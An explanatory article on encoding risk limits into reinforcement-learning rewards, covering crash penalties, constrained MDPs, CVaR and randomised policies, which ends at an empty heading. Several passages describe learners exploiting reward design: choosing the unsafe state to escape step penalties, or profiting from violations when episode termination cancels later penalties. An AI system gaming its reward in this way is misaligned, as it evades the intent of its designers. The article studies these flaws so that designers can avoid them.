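# Can a reward function encode risk constraints for autonomous systems?

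## What does it mean to write a risk constraint into a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each step. Engineers use it, along with planning methods built on the same idea, for driverless cars, robots, drones and software agents. The reward represents whatever they want done, such as distance covered or parcels delivered. Most of these systems can also do harm, and their owners want to keep that harm below some limit. The limit might be built into the reward, or it might have to be a separate rule. Which is possible depends on exactly what "reward" and "risk constraint" mean.

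### Policies, rewards and returns

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state (its position, speed and battery charge, say). It takes an action and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its action in each situation. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour, and the total over one run or trip is the return:

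$$G = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. On a short trip, $\gamma$ can be 1, so the return is the sum of the rewards.

The same policy can produce different returns on different days because traffic, weather and sensors vary. Training and planning therefore aim to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. Researchers write the expected return of a policy $\pi$ as $J(\pi)$, and the best policy is the one with the highest $J$.

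A policy that returns 10 every time has the same expected return as one that returns 20 half the time and 0 the other half. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a review of how engineers measure and control risk, Wang and Chapman (2021) call judging policies by expected return "risk-neutral". Its basic limitation, in their view, is that it ignores everything about the outcomes except their average.

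Designers usually write harm into a reward function as a penalty, an amount subtracted when the harm occurs. A robot that collects empty cans in an office might earn 1 for each can and lose 3 whenever it runs its battery flat and someone has to rescue it. One rescue then cancels the reward from three cans, so if a riskier search pattern yields four extra cans for every extra rescue, it has the higher expected return. Suppose the office manager wants no more than one rescue a month. That is a risk constraint, a limit on harm that must hold however much reward breaking it would bring, and the penalty of 3 does not express it.

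### A delivery vehicle with three choices

One invented example, with round numbers, runs through everything that follows. A delivery vehicle has three options for each trip.

| Option | Reward | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Slow route | 8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Stay parked | 0 | none |

The vehicle earns the route reward whether or not it crashes. Its owner wants at most 1 crash in 10,000 trips.

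The reward in the table has no term for crashes. The fast route has the highest expected return, but its crash rate is ten times the owner's limit. The slow route's crash rate is a tenth of the limit. The owner wants to earn as much as possible, provided that crashes stay within 1 in 10,000. This goal is easy to state in words but hard to express as an equivalent reward function.

### The reward hypothesis

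In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the system receives. If he is right, then in principle some reward function expresses the owner's goal, including the limit on risk.

Not everyone in the field accepts the reward hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it as one of three dogmas that have shaped modern reinforcement learning. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold, without trying to confirm or refute it.

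A goal can be defined precisely in terms of preferences. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, and a policy and its environment together determine a probability distribution over histories. Having a goal means being able to compare any two such distributions and either prefer one or be indifferent. The reward hypothesis is then that, for every goal, there is a reward function, with a suitable discount, under which policy $\pi_1$ has at least as high an expected total reward as $\pi_2$ exactly when $\pi_1$ ranks at least as high as $\pi_2$ under the goal.

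Bowling and colleagues prove that the reward hypothesis holds, for rewards that depend only on the most recent step, if and only if the preferences that define a goal satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The fifth concerns how a preference between two futures changes when the same step comes before both. The dispute over the hypothesis therefore becomes a question of whether particular goals satisfy these axioms, and the paper considers constrained and risk-sensitive goals among the challenges to the hypothesis.

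Requiring a reward function to rank every pair of policies correctly is a demanding standard. The owner of the delivery vehicle could accept a reward function that put the bad policies in the wrong order, as long as it ranked the right policy first. Some constraints can meet this weaker standard but not the stricter one.

It also matters who has the goal. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between a system that holds the preferences itself and one that only receives a number, while a designer holds the preferences. The delivery vehicle is the second kind. Its designer may also observe things the vehicle cannot, such as an insurance claim that arrives a month after the trip.

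### Four different limits

Engineers use "risk constraint" for several requirements that are not interchangeable. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) sorts the constraints in the research literature by type, and four types matter most here.

The strictest is a forbidden state. If $F$ is the set of states that the system must stay out of, the constraint is

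$$\Pr(s_t \in F \text{ at any step } t) = 0.$$

In plain words, the system never enters a forbidden state. Examples of such rules are a minimum distance between a driverless car and everything around it, and a cap on the torque in a robot arm, where exceeding the limit even once can cause irreversible damage. If the delivery example had a rule this strict for crashes, the only option would be to stay parked, because both routes carry some probability of a crash.

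A limit on expected harm is looser. It needs a cost function $c$, which measures harm at each step as the reward function measures success, and a ceiling $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The average total harm per run must not exceed $d$. The harm can be lost money, injuries or wear on a machine. Since only the average counts, a system that often causes scratches and one that very rarely causes a catastrophe can both stay within the limit.

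A chance constraint limits how often a harmful event happens:

$$\Pr(\text{crash during the trip}) \le \delta.$$

The probability of a crash on any one trip must not exceed $\delta$. The owner's rule has this form, with $\delta$ = 1/10,000. Kushwaha and colleagues list uses including spacecraft landings, legged robots that might fall over, and treatment policies in intensive care, where the constraint limits the probability that the patient dies.

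The last two limits overlap. If the cost is 1 when the system enters a failure state and 0 at every other step, the expected total cost is essentially the probability of failure. With a discount factor below 1, however, a late crash counts for less than an early one. And if a run can include several crashes, the expected total is the average number of crashes, not the probability of at least one. Neither complication arises for the delivery vehicle, which makes one short trip and crashes at most once, so its owner's rule is both a chance constraint and a limit on expected harm.

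The probability of a crash does not measure its severity. A chance constraint therefore treats a scraped bumper and a fatal collision alike if both count as a "crash". Wang and Chapman object to purely probabilistic measures for this reason, and cite the International Organization for Standardization's risk management guidelines, which suggest that assessors consider the magnitude of consequences as well as their likelihood.

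Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes in both. It is the average outcome within a chosen worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. For a total loss $Z$ and a worst share $\alpha$, the constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_s \Big( s + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Z - s,\, 0)] \Big) \le d.$$

The average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases must not exceed $d$. The formula reaches its minimum when $s$ is the value at risk, the threshold at which the worst share of cases begins. The second term adds the average amount by which losses exceed that threshold, scaled up because it concerns only a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases.

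Suppose a crash costs the delivery company $50,000. In 100,000 trips on the fast route it can expect about 100 crashes, so the average loss is $50 a trip. The worst 5% of those trips are the 100 crashes and 4,900 trips with no loss, and their average loss is $1,000. The worst 0.1% are all crashes, with an average loss of $50,000. If the share includes all trips, CVaR is the ordinary average of $50. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore matters as much as the choice of $d$, and readers can learn very little about the risk from a CVaR limit if they don't know $\alpha$.

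### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to state a goal like the owner's, with the limit kept separate, is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to a 1999 work by the mathematician Eitan Altman. A CMDP is an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more cost functions $c^{(1)}, \dots, c^{(m)}$ and a limit $d_i$ for each. The problem is to

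$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c^{(i)}}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m,$$

where $J_{c^{(i)}}(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $i$ under policy $\pi$. The policies that meet every limit form the feasible set, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest expected return. The delivery problem fits the template with a single cost, 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a limit of 1/10,000. No amount of reward can make up for an excess of cost, since the two totals never meet in one sum.

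The definition is useful only if at least one policy meets the limits. The delivery vehicle can always meet them by staying parked. A drone already flying over a crowd has no option with zero risk, so it may be unable to meet a limit that looks prudent.

Three of the four constraints fit this form directly. A limit on expected harm already has this form, and a chance constraint fits if a failure is assigned a cost of 1. A forbidden state fits in the same way with the limit set to zero, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it never occurs. Limits on CVaR generally do not fit, because the reward and costs in a CMDP are weighted sums of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. CVaR is not such a sum, so it needs its own algorithms.

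With the CMDP in hand, the question in the heading has an exact meaning. To write a risk constraint into a reward function is to replace the CMDP with an ordinary problem that has a new reward $r'$ and no limits, and still get a policy that solves the original. The obvious candidate is

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a),$$

which charges a price $\lambda$ for each unit of harm. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that weighted sums of this kind need tuning and do not guarantee that the constraint holds.

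### Two senses of honesty

So far the owner's 1 in 10,000 has been a given. In practice somebody has to supply that figure, and somebody else usually has to turn it into rewards and penalties. A specification can be dishonest at either point. ("Honest specification" is a plain description here and not an established term in the field.)

The first sense concerns the people who supply the limit. Designers may ask the owner, the passengers or the residents along the route what crash rate they accept. Their answers are honest if they match the risks these people accept when the consequences are real. An owner who tells the city 1 in 10,000 but sends every vehicle down the fast route whenever orders pile up has reported a limit he does not hold. He need not be lying, because many people have never had to put a number on the risk they accept, and answering a hypothetical question has no consequences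 for them.

The second sense concerns the designers. Once they subtract a finite penalty for a crash, there is an accident rate, the indifference point, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Below that rate, driving has the higher expected return. The indifference point exists whether or not the designers think about it. Continuity, one of the five axioms in the work of Bowling and colleagues, amounts to the existence of a break-even point between a middling outcome and a gamble on a better and a worse one. If a team claims to accept 1 crash in 10,000 trips but its penalty implies an indifference point of 1 in 50, its published specification is dishonest in the second sense, even if the mismatch arose unintentionally during tuning.

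A team can exactly reproduce a risk limit that the owner misreported. Or the residents may answer truthfully, but an engineer then adjusts the crash penalty until the vehicle stops hesitating at junctions, without working out what accident rate the new penalty implies. Anyone with the published rewards and penalties can detect the engineer's error with a little arithmetic, but detecting the owner's error requires observing what he does when orders pile up.

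## When does a penalty for accidents produce safe behaviour?

A finite crash penalty can make the delivery vehicle do what its owner wants. Suppose the designer subtracts an amount $C$ for every crash, and the vehicle picks one option and keeps to it. The expected returns are then

$$\text{fast: } 10 - \frac{C}{1{,}000} \qquad \text{slow: } 8 - \frac{C}{100{,}000} \qquad \text{parked: } 0.$$

The slow route beats the fast one when

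$$8 - \frac{C}{100{,}000} > 10 - \frac{C}{1{,}000}, \quad\text{so}\quad C > \frac{2}{0.00099} \approx 2{,}020.$$

The slow route beats staying parked when $8 > C/100{,}000$, so the penalty $C$ must be below 800,000. When $C$ is between 2,020 and 800,000, the vehicle takes the slow route, whose crash rate is well inside the owner's limit. Below 2,020 it takes the fast route, and above 800,000 it never leaves the depot.

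The upper bound is nearly 400 times the lower one, so a designer with only a rough idea of the crash rates could guess 50,000 and be right. The penalised reward is still a single number, so any standard learning algorithm can use it. This is a large part of why engineers try penalties first.

However, neither bound depends on the owner's limit of 1 in 10,000. A penalty between them separates these three options at these crash rates, but the rates can change. On an icy day they might rise to 1 in 100 on the fast route and 1 in 2,000 on the slow one. With $C$ = 3,000, the slow route still has an expected return of 6.5, so the vehicle drives at five times the permitted crash rate. With $C$ = 80,000, the slow route's expected return is −32 and the vehicle stays parked. Both penalties give the right behaviour in dry weather, but only 80,000 makes the vehicle indifferent between parking and a trip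 worth 8 when the crash rate is exactly 1 in 10,000.

### Failures that the system can always avoid

The delivery vehicle risks a crash whenever it moves, but some machines can avoid accidents entirely. A warehouse robot, for example, will not fall down the stairs if it never approaches them too fast. For systems like this, Massiani, Heim and colleagues proved in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that a finite penalty is always enough to produce safe behaviour.

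The argument starts from the fact that failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car two metres from a wall at 100 km/h has not crashed, but no action will prevent the crash. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure for ever. The designer wants the highest return among policies that never leave the kernel, and hopes to get it by subtracting a penalty $C$ from the reward on failure and otherwise ignoring the constraint.

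Suppose that the system leaves the kernel. Failure is now inevitable, and the proof assumes that it arrives within some maximum number of steps, $T$. Discounting shrinks the penalty in the meantime, but by no more than a factor of $\gamma^T$. If $B$ is the most reward that the system could collect on the way down, a state outside the kernel is worth at most

$$B - C\gamma^T.$$

States inside the kernel have a value that does not depend on $C$ at all, provided the system stays there, because a policy that never fails never pays the penalty. Let $V_{\min}$ be the lowest of these values. Once $C$ is large enough to push $B - C\gamma^T$ below $V_{\min}$, leaving the kernel is always a mistake. Leaving out a term for the reward earned on the step across the boundary, the threshold is

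$$C^* = \frac{B - V_{\min}}{\gamma^{T}}.$$

For any penalty above $C^*$, however large, every optimal policy for the penalised problem avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable and is also optimal for the original constrained problem.

The threshold can still be very large, because $\gamma^T$ is in the denominator. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 20-step delay before failure multiplies the required penalty by about 8, and a 100-step delay multiplies it by about 38,000. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf, using a reward function deliberately designed to favour falling. The robot loses 1 per unit of time while it crosses the shelf and gains 1 per unit of time while it falls. If the fall lasts one unit of time, a penalty of about 4.4 for hitting the floor keeps the robot on the shelf. If the fall lasts five units, the penalty has to be about 295, because the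 later impact is discounted more heavily. A designer who can identify the point of no return should therefore put the penalty there, which in this example is the edge of the shelf.

The penalty needed depends just as much on the rest of the reward function. In a second example, a simplified satellite has to hold a certain height without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward is 1 for sitting exactly at the target, any penalty above zero is enough. Engineers rarely use such a sparse reward, since a learner may take a very long time to find it by chance. A more helpful version gives 1 whenever the satellite is near the right height, whatever its speed. It needs a penalty of 111, because it also rewards satellites that are passing through too fast to avoid failure. Another version penalises high speed and thruster use, which reduces the reward for staying safe, and it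 needs a penalty of at least 136. An engineer who adjusts a reward term to speed up learning may therefore make a sufficient crash penalty insufficient.

The theorem assumes that the system is deterministic, that rewards have an upper and lower limit, and that doomed states fail within a known time. It also covers only exactly optimal policies. Modern systems represent their policies with neural networks, where changing behaviour in one state also changes it in others. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for such policies. They expect the result to hold under random disturbances if some policy can avoid failure whatever the disturbance, but expect penalties to do harm if no such policy exists.

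The proof also covers only a risk limit of zero. The delivery vehicle's only option with no risk is to stay parked, and every penalty above 800,000 keeps it parked, as the theorem implies. An owner who accepts 1 crash in 10,000 trips has a limit above zero, and some such limits cannot be enforced by any fixed penalty.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

Even if bigger penalties are harmless in theory, a very large one can discourage exploration and cause numerical trouble in practice, so there is good reason to look for the smallest penalty that works. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) set out to find it for tasks in which actions can have random results and every run ends in either a safe or an unsafe final state. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of an unsafe ending from every starting point.

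Their simplest example is a chain of four states in which each step carries a penalty of 1. One action takes the system straight into the unsafe state, and the other leads to the goal in two steps. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the best policy is to go there at once, because the total penalty is 1 rather than 2. Raising the penalty for entering the unsafe state above 2 makes going to the goal the best policy.

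The general formula combines two properties of the task. The diameter $D$ is the longest time, on average, that any policy can take to reach an ending. The controllability $\kappa$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending, and takes the value for the two policies that differ least. If the task's rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be below

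$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}\Big\}.$$

Long tasks need large penalties, because the system might otherwise accept failure to escape a long run of negative rewards. Tasks where the system has weak control also need large penalties, because a cautious policy then reduces risk only slightly.

The delivery vehicle fits this framework if staying parked counts as a safe ending. Each trip is one step, so $D$ = 1. Rewards run from 0 to 10. The slow route and staying parked are the two policies closest in risk, differing by 1 in 100,000. The formula gives a reward of −1,000,000 for a crash, and with this penalty the vehicle stays at the depot. Staying there minimises risk, which is how Nangue Tasse and colleagues define safety, but it leaves the owner's parcels undelivered.

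They also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. This is too strong as a general statement, because a crash reward of −900,000 would also keep the vehicle parked. The formula is exact only for the least favourable rewards in the range, for instance if the slow route also had a reward of 10. The theorem also does not apply when two different policies are equally safe from every state, because $\kappa$ is then zero. This will happen often in an open room with many paths to the door.

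A learner cannot easily measure either quantity. The practical algorithm drops $\kappa$ and uses the gap between the highest and lowest values the learner has estimated so far. Whenever the system enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the negative of this gap. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested it on a small grid with a pool of lava, where a quarter of the moves went astray at random. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. They compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5, averaging over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, while large ones slowed learning. The automatic penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when moves went astray more often.

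### Setting the penalty by the risk it produces

A designer with a stated limit on risk can also start from that limit and derive the penalty. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that someone who picks a penalty does not know what probability of failure will result. They are also uneasy about assigning a cost to some failures. For example, they think it inappropriate for the return to combine a chemical plant's yield with the cost of an explosion that could kill people.

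They keep two separate totals for each policy. One is the ordinary expected return $V$. The other is the risk $\rho$, defined as the probability of ever entering an error state. The learner maximises

$$\xi V - \rho,$$

where $\xi$ is a weight that starts at zero. At zero only risk counts, so the learner first finds a policy with roughly the lowest risk it can achieve. If even this policy breaks the user's limit, the user knows that the limit is out of reach. Otherwise the algorithm raises $\xi$ in small steps, learning a new policy each time, until the risk passes the limit.

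When both totals use the same discount factor, maximising $\xi V - \rho$ is equivalent to keeping the original reward and subtracting $1/\xi$ on entering an error state. The method starts with an infinite penalty and lowers it. In the delivery example, the vehicle stays parked at first, switches to the slow route when the penalty falls below 800,000, and switches to the fast route below about 2,020. The fast route exceeds the risk limit of 1 in 10,000, so the search stops and returns the slow route. The designer sets the limit instead of choosing $C$, but someone has to rerun the search if the roads ice over.

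Geibel and Wysotzki tried this on a grid of 36 cells, with 11 error cells along two edges. One goal lay beside the error cells and the other in a safer corner. About one move in five went in the wrong direction, and the limit on risk was 0.13. The policy with the lowest risk met the limit from every cell outside the error zone and had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value averaged 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two of those cells. The search stopped at $\xi$ = 0.64, equivalent to a penalty of about 1.6. The resulting policy fell between the other two and met the limit from every cell outside the error zone.

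The method is a heuristic. It considers only policies that always take the same action in the same state, and it may not converge if the two totals use different discount factors. It also needs an accurate estimate of $\rho$, which is easy to get when the limit is 13% but becomes the main difficulty at the accident rates people expect of cars.

### Why rare accidents make penalties hard to learn from

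*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) gives a statistical argument against relying on a penalty for accidents in driving. In its example of a car learning to overtake, a run without an accident earns between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly. A run with an accident earns $-C$. If accidents have probability $p$, they lower the expected return by $pC$. When $pC$ is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can have a higher expected return than a careful one. To hold accidents to a rate of $p$, the designer therefore needs $C$ to be much larger than $1/p$.

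A penalty of that size makes returns extremely variable. The variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. Accidents alone contribute $pC^2$ to the average squared return, and the average return cannot be further from zero than $pC + (1-p)$. So

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \ \ge\ pC^2 - \big(pC + (1-p)\big)^2 \ \approx\ pC^2.$$

If the probability of an accident is 1 in a million and the penalty is 10 million, accidents lower the expected return by 10, more than the car could gain by overtaking. The first term of the bound is 100 million and the second is only 121, so the variance is about 100 million and the standard deviation is about 10,000. The returns of the best and worst accident-free runs differ by only 2.

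Suppose that the learner updates its policy after every 10,000 simulated overtakes. About 99 batches in 100 will contain no accident, so the estimated penalty per run will be zero and the learner will have no evidence in favour of caution. The remaining batch will usually contain one accident, which puts the estimate at 1,000 per run, a hundred times the true value of 10.

The size of the variance depends partly on the units of reward. Dividing every reward by 10 million would reduce the variance to about one millionth, but the reward for a smooth overtake would shrink by the same factor and be just as hard to detect. Rescaling also doesn't change how many runs a learner needs to see a single accident, which is $1/p$ on average, here a million, whatever the penalty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also consider the usual remedy of subtracting a baseline (an estimate of the typical return),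 so that the system learns only from the difference between the return and the baseline. They argue that this only moves the problem, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. They instead take safety out of the learned part of the system and enforce it with hard constraints.

The argument applies to systems that learn about accidents by having them, in simulation or on the road. A planner that is given the crash probabilities can calculate expected returns directly, as in the delivery example, even with $C$ = 50,000. For a system that learns from accidents, $p$ is the accident rate of its current policy. An untrained policy crashes often, so the penalty gives the system plenty to learn from. As the policy improves, crashes become rarer and the penalty provides less information. Penalties are therefore likely to work well for making a very unsafe policy fairly safe, but much less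 well for reducing a fairly safe policy's accident rate to 1 in a million.

### Low and high penalties compared

Recent experiments in simulation fit the first half of that expectation. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm, with a low penalty and with a high one, as baselines for their own method. In both of their tasks, following the assigned path exactly would break a safety limit. In the first, a simple wheeled vehicle tracks a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side, but it must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre line. In the second, a quadrotor drone is meant to fly a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. For each penalty, they trained ten policies from different random starting points and ran each for 1,000 episodes.

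| Task | Penalty | Episodes with no violation | Typical tracking error | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle | Low | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 8.12 m |
| Wheeled vehicle | High | 100% | 1.11 m | none |
| Drone | Low | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| Drone | High | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 4 mm |

Safety depended almost entirely on the size of the penalty, but the high penalty roughly doubled the wheeled vehicle's tracking error. Yun and colleagues' proposed method, which corrects unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out, avoided this loss of accuracy, with no violations and a tracking error of 0.53 metres, the same as the low-penalty policies. The high penalty was still far safer than two algorithms designed specifically for constrained problems, which completed between 30% and 70% of episodes without a violation.

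A record of no violations in 10,000 episodes is statistically compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. The delivery vehicle's owner would want much more testing before accepting that record as proof of a rate of 1 in 10,000, and would not accept the drone's 99.9%.

Soft actor-critic adds a bonus to the reward for keeping actions random, and a setting called the temperature controls the bonus's size. Randomness helps the system explore, but it also means that the policy gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) showed that no finite penalty can therefore reproduce the constraint exactly, so the 2021 guarantee fails for this kind of training. However, a large enough penalty makes the probability of each unsafe action as small as the designer likes, and above some finite threshold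 the policy's most likely action is always safe. This weaker guarantee may be enough, because engineers often deploy only the most likely action after training. It is less reassuring if the training takes place on a real machine.

In a small grid world with a cliff, raising the temperature eventually overcame any fixed penalty, so a designer who increases one has to increase the other. When the penalty was large enough, though, a higher temperature moved the most likely path away from the cliff, because positions beside it leave fewer safe actions. Similarly, when a simulated pendulum lost 90 points for tipping past 90 degrees, policies trained at higher temperatures held it closer to upright and coped with stronger random disturbances. With a one-legged hopping robot and a penalty of 500, high temperatures sometimes produced a robot that hopped and sometimes one that, like the parked delivery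 vehicle, was safe but did no work. It stood still and collected the small reward for not falling over.

### When ending the episode removes a cost

Many designers also end the episode as soon as something goes wrong, as a second deterrent. Whether this deters anything depends on the sign of the rewards the system would otherwise have collected. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, all rewards were positive, so an early end was itself a punishment. In the four-state chain, every step gave a reward of −1, and the unsafe state was attractive because it stopped these negative rewards.

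In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) found a subtler form of the problem while training a four-legged robot with an arm to work on the Moon. They used a method called Constraints as Terminations, which at each step computes a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 from the worst current violation, such as a joint beyond its limit. The method then multiplies the reward by $1 - \delta$ and ends the episode with probability $\delta$. For a hard constraint, any violation sets $\delta$ to 1.

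Other penalties in the same reward function cause the trouble. Designers commonly subtract penalties for power consumption or jerky movement, and these tend to be largest when the robot breaks a limit. Suppose the robot earns 2 for its task and loses 3 for a surge of power, for a net reward of −1. A violation with $\delta$ = 0.5 changes this to −0.5. A hard violation changes it to 0 and cancels all later penalties too. Either violation leaves the robot better off and weakens the power penalty when it should matter most.

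Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve this by rewriting each penalty as a bonus between zero and some maximum. Instead of losing 3 for a power surge, the robot earns close to 1 for using little power and close to 0 for using a lot. Every term is then non-negative, so multiplying by $1 - \delta$ never increases the reward. In simulated lunar terrain, the trained robot placed its gripper within 3.22 centimetres of the target on average and broke no hard constraints. It violated soft constraints for as little as a tenth of the time that a version trained without constraints did. These results are for the whole system and do not isolate the effect of rewriting the penalties. Some soft violations also remain by design, because a small violation carries only a small chance of ending the episode, and the robot will still commit one when the extra reward outweighs that risk.

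## Which risk constraints can no fixed reward express?

A designer who already knows the right action in every state can always write a reward function that makes it the best one. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) do this by assigning a reward of 0 to the right action and −1 to any other. For the delivery vehicle, the slow route gets 0 and the other two options get −1. This reward doesn't help the designer find the right action, and it doesn't encode the owner's limit of 1 crash in 10,000 trips, so the vehicle will still take the slow route if that route becomes dangerous.

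Skalse and Abate therefore apply the stricter test, in which the reward function must rank every pair of policies correctly. They do so because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward must also rank merely good policies correctly. With a crash penalty of 3,000, for example, the slow route has an expected return of 7.97 and the fast route has 7. A learner that gets within 15% of the best possible return may have settled on the fast route, which has ten times the permitted crash rate.

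A Markovian reward depends only on the current step, and the rewards considered here also stay fixed throughout training. Skalse and Abate prove that, by their definition, such a reward can express a goal built from several expected totals only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those totals. "Earn as much as possible while expected harm stays below $d$" is not a weighted sum, so no such reward can express it except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit.

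### Limits that call for a mixture

Sometimes a fixed reward cannot even single out the best policy. So far the delivery vehicle has picked one option and kept to it. Suppose instead that it chooses at random before each trip, taking the fast route with probability $q$ and the slow route otherwise. It uses up the owner's limit exactly when

$$\frac{q}{1{,}000} + \frac{1-q}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{1}{11}.$$

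The expected reward is then 8 + 2/11, or about 8.18, compared with 8 for the slow route alone. No other policy within the limit earns as much.

No fixed penalty produces this mix, as a graph of the options shows. If each option is a point, with crash probability on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, the three options form a triangle and their random mixtures fill it. A penalty $C$ gives the same score to all points on a line of slope $C$, so the highest score is at a corner of the triangle unless the line is parallel to an edge, in which case all points on that edge tie. The owner's limit is a vertical line that crosses the edge between the slow and fast routes one eleventh of the way along. That edge has a slope of about 2,020, and at this penalty every mixture of the two routes scores 7.98, including taking the fast route every time. At a slightly lower penalty the vehicle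 always takes the fast route, and at a slightly higher one it never does.

Csaba Szepesvári makes the same point in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) using two states, left and right. In the left state, the system can stay, which scores 0 on both the reward and a second measure, or move right, which scores 1 on the reward and −1 on the second measure. In the right state, it can only stay, which scores 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the average score on the second measure must not fall below zero.

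Suppose the system starts on the left three times out of four. Always moving gives an average of −0.5 on the second measure, which breaks the limit. Never moving meets the limit but earns an average reward of only 0.25. Moving one time in three brings the second measure to zero and earns 0.5, twice as much as any permissible policy without randomness. How often the system should move also depends on where it is likely to start. If it starts on the left nine times out of ten, it should move only one time in nine. An ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, always has a single policy that is best from every start.

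A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on a cost that an algorithm adjusts until the limit on that cost is met. Even if a designer knew the final weight and subtracted the weighted cost from the reward, an optimal policy for the new reward could still break the limit. In Szepesvári's example, the final weight is 1, so moving right scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying. Every policy is therefore optimal, including the one that always moves and breaks the limit.

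This happens because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. If no deterministic policy is optimal in the constrained problem, maximising the reward with a crash penalty is not enough to find the right policy. The right policy does maximise that reward, but so do others, and the reward cannot distinguish between them. Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, but only an even mix leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, 1 fast trip in 11 is the only mix of the two routes at which the crash penalty should stay the same. With more fast trips, crashes exceed the limit and the penalty should rise, while with fewer it should fall.

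*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that the difficulty extends to a wider class of goals, those stated as a convex function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. This class includes constrained problems, imitating an expert and exploring an environment thoroughly. For example, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner should spend equal time in every room. It will stay in whichever room the reward favours, or can sit anywhere if the reward favours none. The paper recasts such problems as a game in which one player chooses the policy and another sets the rewards, so the reward that its title calls "enough" changes during training.

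### Would an owner want the mixture?

Over 100,000 trips, the slow route earns 800,000 and leads to about 1 crash, while the mixture earns about 818,000 and leads to about 10 crashes. The owner would gain about 2,020 for each additional crash, and many owners would refuse that trade. An owner who refuses meant 1 in 10,000 as a ceiling, not as an allowance to use up. He also weighs crashes below the ceiling against earnings, at a rate he has not told the designer.

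Whether the mixture meets the limit also depends on whom the limit protects. Every fast trip has a crash probability of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. If the owner promised each customer, or each pedestrian along the route, a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 per trip, he breaks that promise on 1 trip in 11. The mixture is acceptable if he only promised the city a maximum crash rate for the whole fleet.

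Szepesvári considers randomisation "just too hard to sell" in many applications, including autonomous driving. Engineers can make random choices reproducible with carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers, but that does not help them explain to a crash victim why the vehicle took the dangerous route that day. Little randomness is needed, since a problem with $n$ limits always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states. However, ruling out randomness can make the problem much harder. Szepesvári shows that checking whether some policy without randomness meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large problems.

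The check is easy for the delivery vehicle. The answer is the slow route, which any fixed penalty between 2,020 and 800,000 will select. The need for mixing disproves the claim that rewards can express every limit, but always taking the slow route costs this owner only about 2% of his earnings. A dispatcher could recover that 2%, and probably more, by reserving the fast route for the most urgent parcel in every eleven.

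### A penalty sets a price and a limit sets a quantity

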